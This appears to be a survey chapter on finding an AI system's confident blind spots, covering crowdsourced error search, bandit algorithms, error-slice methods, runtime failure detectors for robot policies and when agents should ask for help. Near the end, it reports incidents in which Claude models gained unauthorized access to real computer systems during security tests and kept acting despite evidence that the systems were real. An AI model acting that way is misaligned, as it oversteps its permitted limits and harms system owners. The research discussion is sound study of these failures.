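Classifiers, which assign each input to a category, can also make the same confident mistake repeatedly. Researchers searched for such errors in classifiers before anyone looked for them in reinforcement learning. Some parts of their methods also work for agents, but others depend on conditions that don't hold when an agent acts in the world.

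### Known and unknown unknowns

Suppose a classifier learns to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. It may learn to rely on color alone, and then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. This example comes from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017).

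A known unknown is an error that the classifier makes with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one that it makes with high confidence, like its error on the white dog. Engineers can find known unknowns by checking the least confident predictions first, but the white dog would be among the last pictures they checked.

The pictures also show noses and whiskers, which would identify a dog of any color. The white dog is therefore like an ambulance whose flashing lights the agent senses but ignores. An unobserved feature would correspond to a dog and a cat with identical pictures.

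### Paying people to find errors

The term and an early way of finding such errors come from *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. The results here are from the 2011 workshop version, which was followed by a journal version in 2015. One of their classifiers detected hate speech on web pages, so that companies could keep their advertisements off those pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random has to look at about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it flagged by mistake.

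Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. The basic pay was a cent, with a bonus of up to 50 cents for an error, depending on how confident the classifier was in its wrong answer. Higher confidence earned a larger bonus.

The design took several attempts. At first, people had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the system began showing the classifier's answer immediately, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for each kind of error.

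In the final version, the hate-speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages people submitted, compared with 9% of pages in the usual check, a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These percentages probably overstate the gain in efficiency, because people could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, and the pages they tried but didn't submit weren't counted.

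The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. In a quarter of the errors that people found, the classifier labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the random sample were made with low confidence.

To find out whether the submitted errors were just oddities, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to distinguish the offensive pages the classifier had missed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The model did well on submitted errors it hadn't seen, so those errors followed patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the submitted ones, so the two methods were finding different problems.

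In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that machines implicitly treat the data they have as the whole world, while people can think of examples that are missing from it. This would help with ambulances, because a person can suggest one even if no recording contains any.

### Grouping cases and choosing which to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people the simpler job of labeling cases that an algorithm picks. The algorithm starts with unlabeled cases that the classifier has confidently put in one class, such as every picture it calls a cat with confidence above 0.65. The algorithm can query an oracle for the true label of any case, but only a limited number of times. It doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of how the classifier works.

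The method assumes that errors concentrate in certain kinds of cases and that the available features can describe those kinds. If no feature distinguished white dogs from white cats, finding one white dog would not help find the next. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that no learning method could then beat blind search.

The algorithm first sorts the cases into groups, each described by a short rule such as "white and short-haired". A good group contains cases with similar features and similar confidence scores, and it differs from the other groups in both. If the classifier gives two similar cases similar confidence, it probably reached both predictions in the same way, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so the algorithm adds one rule at a time. Each rule has a penalty, which is larger for long rules and for groups of dissimilar cases, and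 the algorithm picks the rule that covers the most remaining cases relative to its penalty.

The second stage treats the groups as slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better. Problems of this kind are called multi-armed bandits. Here, each play is a query to the oracle about a random case from one group, and its payout is

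u = 1 − γ · cost if the case is an error, and u = −γ · cost if it isn't.

Each query has a cost between 0 and 1, weighted by γ. In the picture experiment, γ was 0.2 and every query cost 1, so a query scored 0.8 if it found an error and −0.2 otherwise.

The algorithm queries each group once. After that, it always chooses the group with the highest score,

ū + √(2 ln N / n),

where ū is the group's average payout so far, n is the number of queries in that group and N is the number in all groups. The second term is a bonus for groups that the algorithm knows little about. Both the average and the counts give less weight to older queries, in a way described below.

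Suppose there are three groups of pictures that the classifier calls cats: 5 white chihuahuas, 50 brown dogs and 50 white cats. The first three queries, one per group, find two errors and one real cat. The scores then develop like this:

| Group | After 3 queries | After 4 queries | After 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| White chihuahuas | 2.28 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| Brown dogs | 2.28 | 2.43 | 2.05 |
| White cats | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.56 |

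The two groups of dogs are tied after three queries. Suppose the algorithm picks a chihuahua for the fourth query and finds another error. The average reward for chihuahuas stays at 0.8, but their bonus shrinks, so the algorithm picks a brown dog for the fifth query. It finds an error there too and returns to the chihuahuas for the sixth. The score for white cats rises slowly while the algorithm isn't querying them, so with enough queries it would check them again.

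Older queries need less weight because each query removes a case from its group. If a group has n₁ cases left just after a query and n₂ left now, that query has a weight of n₂/n₁. For example, a group of ten cases contains five errors, and the first five queries find them all, while the next three find none. The plain average error rate is then 63%, although the last two cases are both correct. The weighted average is 41%, so the algorithm will move on from this group sooner.

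### How well the search worked

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with a query budget of 20% of the confident cases:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative. The researchers removed some kinds of negative sentence from the training half.
- 10,000 sentences about films, to label subjective or objective, with similar gaps in the training half.
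- 50,000 Amazon reviews, where the classifier trained on reviews of electronics and then had to judge reviews of books.
- 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and only cats of other colors in the training half.

To check the grouping, they measured how evenly the errors were spread over the groups, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each group's share of all the errors. If four groups contain 12 errors each, H is 2. If they contain 35, 5, 4 and 4, it is about 1.27. The entropy was 32% to 37% lower than with random groups of the same number and sizes. That is roughly the difference between these two examples, so the grouping concentrated the errors but left some in other groups.

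The researchers compared their full method with simpler ones by measuring how much payout each lost relative to the best possible choices. Their method lost the least, doing better than selecting cases at random, by lowest confidence, or by least similarity to the training data. The last of these, a form of novelty detection, did worse even though it had access to the training data. In the picture experiment, the algorithm soon made fewer queries about white cats but kept querying white chihuahuas until none were left.

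These payouts overcount discoveries because every confident error counts as one. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes about 20 errors in 100 predictions made with 80% confidence. A group of predictions suggests a systematic problem only if its error rate is well above what the classifier's confidence implies.

### Finding different kinds of error

A search that keeps returning to its best group can find many errors but reveal little about the classifier's problems. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, gave the bandit method a classifier trained without black cats that mistook some cats for dogs. Most of the first errors it returned were nearly identical pictures of tabby cats near a cage. Another tabby picture would have received the same reward as the first example of a new problem. The reward also didn't depend on whether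 the errors showed how far a problem extended, or whether they came from a common kind of case or a very rare one.

Bansal and Weld proposed to reward coverage instead. With S as the set of errors found so far, the total value of a search is

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q),

where the sum is over all the confident cases x, c(x) is the classifier's confidence, and the maximum is over the errors q in S. The similarity falls from 1 toward 0 as two cases become less alike.

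Suppose one region has three similar cases and another has two, each with a confidence of 1. Similarity is 0.9 within a region and 0 between regions. An error in the first region is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. A second error there adds only 0.1, while one in the other region adds 1.9.

Their algorithm uses the classifier's confidence and earlier results in the same group to estimate how likely each case is to be an error. It then queries the case with the largest expected gain. On their own versions of the same four datasets, it achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit method. On average, it reached 60.9% of what a similar algorithm achieved when given the location of every error in advance.

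The comparison favors the new algorithm, because the bandit method wasn't designed to maximize coverage. Covering cases that resemble an error also raises the score, even if the classifier gets them right. Still, finding five different problems helps someone understand a classifier more than finding five examples of the same problem.

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combined paid searchers with a bandit algorithm. The searchers receive a rule that the classifier seems to follow and look for an example that fits the rule but that the classifier labels wrongly. If the rule is that any animal that isn't black is a cat, a person would quickly think of a white dog.

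### From single errors to groups of errors

More recent work looks for groups of errors, called error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice as a set of cases that are similar enough for a person to interpret and whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a threshold. These methods usually need a labeled set of test cases, so they help organize errors that the labels already reveal, whereas the methods of 2016 to 2018 had to choose which cases to label.

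Early slice methods grouped errors by a neural network's internal representation of each input. People or captioning programs then had to work out what each group had in common. According to *HiBug2* (2025), several studies found that these groups often weren't coherent. Other methods first tag each image with properties such as "night" or "partly hidden", then search for combinations of tags on which the classifier makes many errors.

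In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that tags are too simple for programs that locate objects in images, because an error may depend on how objects are arranged. In their system, a language model proposes causes of failure, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and a second model scores how well each object fits the description. The system keeps a proposed cause only if errors become more common as the fit improves, which helps filter out causes the language model made up.

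To test it, Zhang and colleagues had three experts define 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The system's precision among its top ten results was 0.73 for object detection, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. But the researchers replaced all errors outside the 42 kinds with correct answers, so the benchmark can't measure whether a system finds failures the experts hadn't thought of.

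An explanation from an outside language model may also miss the real cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using classifiers that first predict a list of concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base their diagnosis only on those. The method changes one predicted concept at a time to see which affect the diagnosis most, then groups errors that involve the same mistakes about these concepts. It recovered known biases better than earlier methods. But its explanations can contain only listed concepts, so a missing concept would show up, at best, as an odd pattern in the others.

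Since people can't review every group, Konforti and colleagues also rank them. Groups rank higher when their members are similar and get the same wrong answer. The score includes a factor of

1 − e^(−N/τ),

where N is the size of the group and τ is a setting. A group of size τ keeps 63% of its score, and one a tenth as large keeps about 10%. This filters out noise, but it would also push a handful of ambulances to the bottom of the list. A search for blind spots should also take into account how much each error costs.

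The approach in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) could help with unobserved features. It uses written reports and other records, as well as the images, to examine medical image classifiers. These records may contain a distinction that the classifier never receives. Similarly, engineers could use sound recordings to group a driving agent's errors, even if the agent has no microphone.

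### What carries over to agents

Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded in their 2020 paper that the bandit method doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because the states an agent visits aren't independent samples, several actions may be acceptable in one state, and some mistakes are catastrophic. The basic idea of the search still applies. Blind spots are systematic, so an agent can group similar observations and use the feedback so far to decide where to ask next.

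The grouping is less informative when a feature is unobserved. It can still separate large white vehicles from small red ones, given the correlation that blind-spot models also depend on, but ambulances and white vans will always be in the same group. If one in 200 of these vehicles is an ambulance, the average reward for a query in this group is −0.195 under the picture experiment's reward values, compared with −0.2 in a group with no errors, so the algorithm would have almost no basis for choosing this group over the other.

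Basing the reward on the size of the loss would fix this. Driving past an ambulance loses 100 in value, so if finding that error earned a reward of 100, the average reward in this group would rise to 0.3. The search would still find the first ambulance only by chance, but the reward would then favor searching the group further.

A more basic difference is that a classifier's case has one true label, so the algorithm removes the case from its group once the oracle gives that label. An acceptable label doesn't settle an agent's observation, so the observation has to stay in the group. The rule for weighting older queries depends on groups shrinking with every query, so it no longer applies.

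The possibility of several acceptable actions is easier to handle. The search can ask whether the agent's action was acceptable, which again has a yes-or-no answer, instead of asking for the correct action. If it counted action mismatches as errors, it would gain 0.1 per query on a highway where the agent and a driver harmlessly chose different lanes 30% of the time, and would waste its queries there.

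The bandit's bonus for unfamiliar groups assumes that each query is an independent random draw. If an agent followed one van for ten time steps, the algorithm would count ten queries and cut the bonus to about a third of its value after a single query. It would then stop favoring that group too early. Counting each encounter once would be a reasonable correction. The agent's behavior also affects which states it meets. If it starts asking for help and pulling over, it will reach different situations from the ones in which it collected its labels.

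The hardest condition to replace is the free choice of queries. A classifier's test cases are all stored in a file, and the algorithm can query any of them at the same price, such as a few cents to label a picture of a white dog. An agent has to reach a state before it can get feedback there. If one trip in a thousand involves an ambulance, 20 queries about ambulances take about 20,000 trips. Getting feedback can also be dangerous, because the agent may have to make a mistake, or come close to making it, to find out that it is one.

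In the Catcher experiments, blind-spot models trained on randomly chosen states did far better under a strict oracle than those trained on corrections or demonstrations, which gives an idea of how much it helps to choose states freely.

Recorded driving would restore some of this freedom. Engineers could compute what the agent would have done at each recorded moment, group these moments, and have people judge the agent's choices without putting anyone at risk. These people would need recordings that capture the true state, including sound if the siren matters. Like demonstrations, though, the recordings would miss the dangers that good drivers avoid.

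Paying people to think of failures avoids even that limit. Someone could suggest an ambulance approaching from behind, and an engineer could work out the agent's feature values in that situation and look up the action in its policy. This would reveal the failure without putting the agent on a road. Attenberg and colleagues tried the approach only on web pages, where a submission is a single input. For an agent, people would also have to judge whether it could reach the situation they describe and whether its action there would be unacceptable.

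### An agent that recognizes new states

*Unknown unknown* has a different meaning in Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. There, it is a state that the agent didn't know existed. Their example is a spacecraft that has learned the values of states on its home planet and then leaves it. The agent starts with a set of known states. Whenever it reaches a state outside the set, it adds that state and gives each action there the average value that the action has across the known states:

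Q(s_new, a) = (1/n) Σ Q(s, a),

where the sum is over the n known states. If braking is worth 2, 4 and 6 in three known states, it starts at 4 in the new one. After that, the agent learns about the new state in the usual way.

The proof depends on using the average. The learning algorithm's estimates must be at least as high as the true values so that it keeps trying actions that might be good. Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, unknown states are worth no more than the average known state. Under that assumption, the average of the high estimates is also high enough for a new state, but a fraction of that average might not be.

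They prove that in T episodes of learning, the agent will probably discover every state within the first √T, or within 100 episodes out of 10,000. Its total loss compared with the best policy grows at most in proportion to

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

apart from logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The last term is the price of starting without a full list of states. All three terms grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode approaches zero.

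The result depends on the strong assumption that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to any other state. With episodes of 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, that minimum is about 0.4% per step. Since the probabilities of all possible next states can't add up to more than 1, the world can have at most 244 states. On a real road, the chance of an ambulance appearing at any given step is far below 0.4%.

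The model also assumes that the agent can tell when a state is new. When the ambulance and the van give the same observation, the agent finds that observation on its list of known states, with a value based on thousands of vans, so it adds no new state and drives on. If the agent senses the lights but ignores them, comparing its full input with the list would reveal a new state, but it would also flag irrelevant differences, such as the first red tree the agent sees.

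Even an agent that recognized the ambulance as new would probably drive past it the first time. In a new state, the agent takes the action with the highest average value over the states it knows, which on most roads is to keep driving. It would learn from the penalty and pull over for later ambulances. A bound on total loss allows for a mistake like this in each new state, but if the mistake is dangerous, the agent needs a warning before it acts.

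## Agents that learn their own features from raw input

The methods so far assume that the agent describes its situation with a list of features. Many current agents have no such list and instead receive camera images or text, from which a neural network learns features during training. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues pointed out that nobody can specify such an agent's representation in advance, so an engineer can't look up whether the agent has a feature for ambulances.

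### How a network can lose a distinction

It helps to think of the network as having two parts. An encoder, φ, turns the observation o into a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, z = φ(o), and the rest of the network chooses an action from z. A camera image of an ambulance differs from one of a white van in thousands of pixels, so the agent receives two different observations. It will still take the same action for both if

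φ(o_ambulance) = φ(o_van).

This is also state aliasing, but the network causes it instead of the sensors. The two vectors don't have to be equal, only close enough that the rest of the network outputs the same action.

Training pushes the encoder to keep whatever improves the agent's results, so a network trained without ambulances can discard flashing lights without doing worse in training. But it may still keep them, because developers often start a robot's network from one already trained on images and text from the internet, which include plenty of ambulances. The network may then represent an ambulance differently from a van, but the part that chooses actions may not use the difference.

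The right repair depends on where the distinction between ambulances and vans is lost. If the image doesn't show it, the feature is unobserved and the car needs another sensor. If the image shows it but z doesn't, the encoder needs retraining. If z contains it but the action doesn't depend on it, retraining the part that chooses actions may be enough. Comparing recordings of the two vehicles can show whether the sensors capture a difference, but not what the network does with it.

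An engineer can test whether z contains a concept such as "ambulance ahead" by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from z. If the probe works on new recordings, z contains the concept. The engineer can then change that part of z and see whether the action changes, to find out whether the policy uses the concept.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On a real robot arm, probes could read every concept the researchers tried, such as whether the robot had grasped an object. To test which concepts the policy used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They kept a feature's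 name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the name was correct at least 90% of the times the feature was active in new attempts.

They then held one named feature at a high value while a simulated robot worked. In the OpenVLA policy, this made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of the 14 motion features, up from at most 25%. In another policy, π0.5, raising the feature for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. The policy clearly depended on this feature, but someone going by its name would have expected the opposite effect.

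The same tests could show whether a driving network represents ambulances and whether its actions depend on that representation. But someone would first have to think to test for ambulances, and then collect labeled images of them.

### When no observation repeats

Raw input also causes a problem for label aggregation. An agent with four listed features may record "large white vehicle, 20 meters ahead" many times, which gives that one state several labels. An agent with a camera that drives past white vans ten times records ten different images, each with one label. As explained earlier, the Dawid-Skene algorithm can't estimate error rates from single labels.

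The 2020 definition of a blind spot also becomes less useful, because if every image is unique, each picture of an ambulance is a separate blind spot that the agent will never see again. The agent needs to learn about a group of similar images instead.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore suggested clustering similar states before combining their labels. The size of the clusters matters a great deal. If the agent has 1,000 labeled images and 1,000 clusters, each cluster still has only one label. With 50 clusters, each has 20 labels on average, which may be enough to estimate the error rates. With a single cluster for all vehicles, one correction at an ambulance would mark every vehicle as a blind spot, and the agent would constantly ask for help.

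The result also depends on how the system measures similarity. If it compares pixels, it may group an ambulance at night with vans at night instead of with ambulances at noon. If it compares the vectors z, it groups situations that the policy treats alike, which suits a blind-spot model better. But if z omits the flashing lights, ambulances and vans fall into the same cluster and their labels conflict, as they did with listed features. The original method can handle such conflicts, so clustering by z seems the better choice.

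Another suggestion was to learn domain-independent features, which capture the essentials of a task regardless of how it looks. These could help an agent recognize a road in both a crude simulator and a real city. But a network that learns to ignore differences in appearance between the simulator and the world may also ignore the ambulance's flashing lights, since they are part of its appearance.

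Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) proposed a library of high-level features taken from other deep networks, such as a car detector. The search for missing features could then work as before, by finding which ones in the library help predict what a person does. If the library included a detector for emergency lights, the agent could recover a distinction that its own network had lost. The researchers hoped that developers could share one library across many applications. However, the library would contain only features that somebody had already thought of or that another network had learned.

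The 2020 paper also suggested predicting future states in a compressed representation, because predicting whole images is hard. This would make it easier to spread a correction to later states. The paper suggested using a deep network for the blind-spot model, with artificially varied training examples where repeating the rare ones isn't enough. For example, a network trained on 19 copies of the same ambulance photograph may learn to recognize the street behind the ambulance.

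Ramakrishnan and colleagues left all of these ideas to future work, and other researchers have since tried parts of them for different purposes. For example, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, compressed images from a racing game into a small learned simulator. People compared pieces of driving in this simulator and gave reasons for their preferences. The named features of Ahmed and colleagues resemble a feature library, but they come from the policy's own network, so they can't recover information that the network has lost.

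### Detecting failures while a robot acts

Robotics researchers have taken a more direct approach to policies with raw input. They build detectors that monitor a policy as it runs and raise an alarm when the current attempt seems likely to fail, rather than predicting which observations are blind spots. Most of the policies they study learned by imitating people rather than by reinforcement learning, but either kind can fail to distinguish situations that require different actions.

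Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, read the policy's internal activations. They noticed that when a policy was failing, the numbers in its network moved into roughly the same region whatever the task was. Their detector takes the vector e from the network's last layer at each step and passes it to a small network, g, which turns it into a number. In one version, the failure score at time t is the running total

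s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The detector trains on both successful and failed attempts. It needs to know only how each attempt ended, not when it went wrong.

The researchers tested the detector on three policies in simulated tasks such as moving objects around a table, and kept some tasks out of training. On those unseen tasks, a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best competing method reached 74%. Methods that relied on the policy's confidence in its own outputs reached only 54% to 62%, so confidence was a poor guide even to ordinary failures. The detector also worked well on a real robot arm, after training on 30 successful and 30 failed real attempts at each of ten tasks.

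Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the policy's actions. Many robot policies produce a short plan of future movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. Two successive plans overlap, and the detector measures how much they disagree. Suppose a robot plans to move 2 cm in each of the next three steps. After the first step, it makes a new plan, which starts with −1 cm and 3 cm where the old one had 2 cm and 2 cm. The disagreement is the average squared difference,

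(3² + 1²) / 2 = 5.

If the new plan had matched the old one, this number would be 0. The detector also measures the overall size of the planned movements, because large corrections often come before a failure. A small network combines these two numbers with the time elapsed and a description of the task.

With 50 training attempts per task, the detector ranked failed attempts above successful ones 74% of the time on unseen simulated tasks, using only the first quarter of each attempt. The method of Gu and colleagues did so 65% of the time. The detector did much worse when Huang and colleagues moved it from the simulator to a real humanoid robot. It was right in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a toy pear and 5 of 12 to pick up a milk carton. On each task, the better of always raising the alarm and never raising it would have been right at least 6 times. Gu and colleagues' detector, when trained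 in the simulator, was right only 2 and 3 times. The samples are small, but they suggest that a failure detector can suffer from the same gap between simulator and world as the policy it monitors.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, avoid the need for failed attempts. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, they take a network g with fixed random weights and train another network, f, to copy its outputs on inputs from successful attempts. The score is the copying error,

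‖f(o) − g(o)‖,

which is small for inputs like those in training and tends to be large for others. Both networks use the policy's own encoder.

The detector measures uncertainty by sampling many plans from the policy for the same observation and computing their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. A robot that could pick up either of two blocks may produce two tight groups of plans, which count as fairly certain even though the groups are far apart. Plans that scatter in all directions count as uncertain.

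The researchers used 50 successful attempts for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They caused failures by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. The detector caught 91% of the failures, on average about 30% into the time allowed, but it raised a false alarm in 35% of the successful attempts.

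Römer and colleagues prove that, under familiar conditions, the chance of a false alarm in a successful attempt stays below a limit the user chooses. The proof doesn't limit the number of missed failures, and setting such a limit would require examples of failure. The proof also doesn't cover the type of alarm threshold that produced the 91% result. With the better of the two types the proof does cover, the detector caught 72% of failures and raised an alarm in 16% of successes.

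Ahmed and colleagues also built a detector from their named features. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. On a real robot, its main version was not reliably better than guessing, partly because an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect. The detector also describes what went wrong. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active before the one for being near the bowl, it reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. With OpenVLA, these descriptions were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, mainly because the list of concepts didn't cover enough stages of the tasks.

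### A confident action in a familiar scene

None of these tests included a case like the ambulance, where the agent acts confidently and consistently in a scene that looks familiar. Each detector's response to such a case would follow from what it measures. In the table, "same as a van" means the detector would score the ambulance and a white van the same until the consequences of the mistake became visible.

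| Detector | Nothing in the input shows the difference | The network loses the difference | The network represents it, but the action doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: last-layer activations | Same as a van | Same as a van | Could learn to raise an alarm |
| Huang and colleagues: successive plans | Same as a van | Same as a van | Same as a van |
| Römer and colleagues: unfamiliar input and uncertain actions | Same as a van | Same as a van | No alarm while the actions stay certain |
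| Ahmed and colleagues: named features | Same as a van | Same as a van | Could learn to raise an alarm |

The detector that compares plans can't help in any of these cases. If an agent drives past the ambulance as it would past a van, its successive plans agree and the movements are small. The detector receives only the actions, so it can't use the flashing lights even if the camera shows them clearly.

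FIPER might register the lights as unfamiliar, but it would not raise an alarm because the agent is certain about driving on. Römer and colleagues also tried a version that raises an alarm if either condition holds, which could catch this case. Its more selective form caught 93% of failures but also raised an alarm in 57% of successful attempts, which is too often to be of much use in a car.

The detectors that read activations have a better chance when the network still represents the lights, because they can learn to respond to information the policy doesn't use. The one from Gu and colleagues reads only the last layer, though, and by then the network may have dropped whatever doesn't affect the action. Both detectors also learn from labels that record whether the robot completed its task. A car that blocks an ambulance usually still reaches its destination, so these labels would train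 the detectors to treat the trip as a success. Someone would have to label such trips as failures, which requires the kind of human judgment that corrections provide.

A monitor with its own representation could pick up information that the policy has lost. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a system called Sentinel that includes such a monitor. One part of Sentinel checks whether the policy's plans are consistent over time. Some failing policies stay consistent, such as when a robot stalls or drifts away from its task, so a vision-language model also checks video of the robot for progress. Together, the two parts detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

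To catch the ambulance problem, an engineer could ask the same kind of model whether anything in the scene calls for a different action. The model has probably learned about ambulances from internet data, even if the driving policy was never trained on one. Asking about progress wouldn't reveal the problem, because the car is making excellent progress.

Telling an ambulance from a van means recognizing an object, and there is some evidence that vision-language models are better at this than at other kinds of judgment. *FailBench* (2026) tested how well these models judge whether a robot has succeeded. Manual inspection of the errors showed that the models mostly caught failures involving the wrong object or color but mostly missed physical ones, such as a grasp that slipped. The study did not count the two kinds, and it also found that a model sometimes reported things that weren't in the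 images. In driving, the model would also have to answer before the car drove past, whereas Sentinel uses its vision-language model for failures that don't need an immediate response. If the difference doesn't show in the camera image, this monitor has the same problem as the others.

### Evidence of reality in a language model's input

Language-model agents can also receive important evidence that has little effect on what they do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real.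 Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to interpret it as signs of a real system. This resembles an ignored feature, because the distinction was in the input and the model could recognize it. But when Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible real harm more often and still acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 had a suitable response but needed far too much evidence to use it, unlike an agent that has learned to ignore flashing lights, which wouldn't pull over for brighter ones because it has no other response to them. Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no single cause in the model's training. A failure to distinguish simulation from reality can't explain another incident, in which Claude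 Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but went ahead, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

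## Asking, handing over and avoiding

When a blind-spot model flags a large white vehicle ahead, the driving agent has three options. It can ask the oracle for one action and then return to its own policy. It can hand over control, so that a person drives until the vehicle has passed. Or it can avoid such encounters, for instance by taking a street where ambulances are rare. Asking takes a moment of someone's attention, handing over requires a person who is ready to drive, and a detour takes time.

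### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that would otherwise follow its old policy should ask when

chance of error × cost of the error > cost of the question.

In the earlier example with one ambulance among 200 large white vehicles, driving on has an expected loss of 0.5, so a question is worth asking if its penalty is less than 0.5. An agent that can also change its own action should compare asking with the best it can do alone. If 2% of the vehicles are ambulances, its best option alone is to pull over every time, so it should ask only if the penalty is at most 0.98.

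The blind-spot model doesn't supply the chance of error, because an agent at a blind spot may currently be in one of the harmless states. The expected loss is

b × w × L,

where b is the probability that the observation is a blind spot, w is how often the agent is in a bad state when it meets such a blind spot, and L is the loss from the error. With b = 0.9, w = 0.05 and L = 100, the expected loss is 4.5. An agent that mistook b for the chance of error would calculate 90 and pay up to twenty times too much for an answer.

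The agent should therefore ask when b is greater than c/(wL), where c is the penalty for asking a question. With the same w and L, asking is worthwhile when b is above 0.2 if c is 1, and when b is above 0.8 if c is 4. If c is 6, asking is not worthwhile even when the observation is certainly a blind spot.

If the corrections are reliable, the Dawid-Skene algorithm's estimate of r gives a rough value for w, but only as an average over all blind spots. Yes-or-no labels contain no information about L. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) suggest letting people rate an action's quality on a continuous scale instead, which could help provide that information.

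Their experiments didn't weigh errors against questions in this way. The researchers set the threshold for asking from the estimated share of blind spots, and in training they treated a missed blind spot and a needless question as equally bad. They note that where errors do more harm than questions, a different threshold could earn more reward, though the agent would ask more questions. They left this tradeoff to future work.

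### Results in Flappy Bird

In the altered version of Flappy Bird, the agent has to approach copper pipes low but can't tell them from steel ones. The table gives each agent's reward when help was available and the share of steps at which it asked for help. The last three agents used blind-spot models trained on different kinds of feedback.

| Agent | Reward, strict oracle | Questions, strict oracle | Reward, lenient oracle | Questions, lenient oracle |
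|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, raw | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |

With a lenient oracle, the agent trained on corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, and it asked for help at only 14% of its steps. The agent trained on raw demonstrations asked more often and closed only 39% of the gap. But even the agent trained on corrections scored 138 points below always asking, which is more than a full penalty for approaching a copper pipe too high.

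This experiment had no penalty for asking, so always asking was bound to do best. Suppose instead that asking at every step of a game lowers the score by K in total, and that games last about equally long for all agents. Always asking then scores 12.7 − K, and the agent trained on corrections, which asks selectively, scores −125.4 − 0.14K. Selective asking scores higher than always asking when K is above about 161. When K is above about 1,360, never asking would score higher than selective asking.

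With a lenient oracle, using reviewed demonstrations led to worse results than never asking. The oracle had approved the agent's first moves toward copper pipes, so the agent didn't ask there and ended up flying high.

This explains a reward close to −316, since an agent that never asks also flies high, but it doesn't explain the further loss of 57 points. Some of that loss may be chance. Another likely reason is that a few isolated answers can do harm. The oracle names the action with the highest Q\*, a value that assumes the best actions will follow. The agent instead returns to its old policy, so the value it gets may be much lower.

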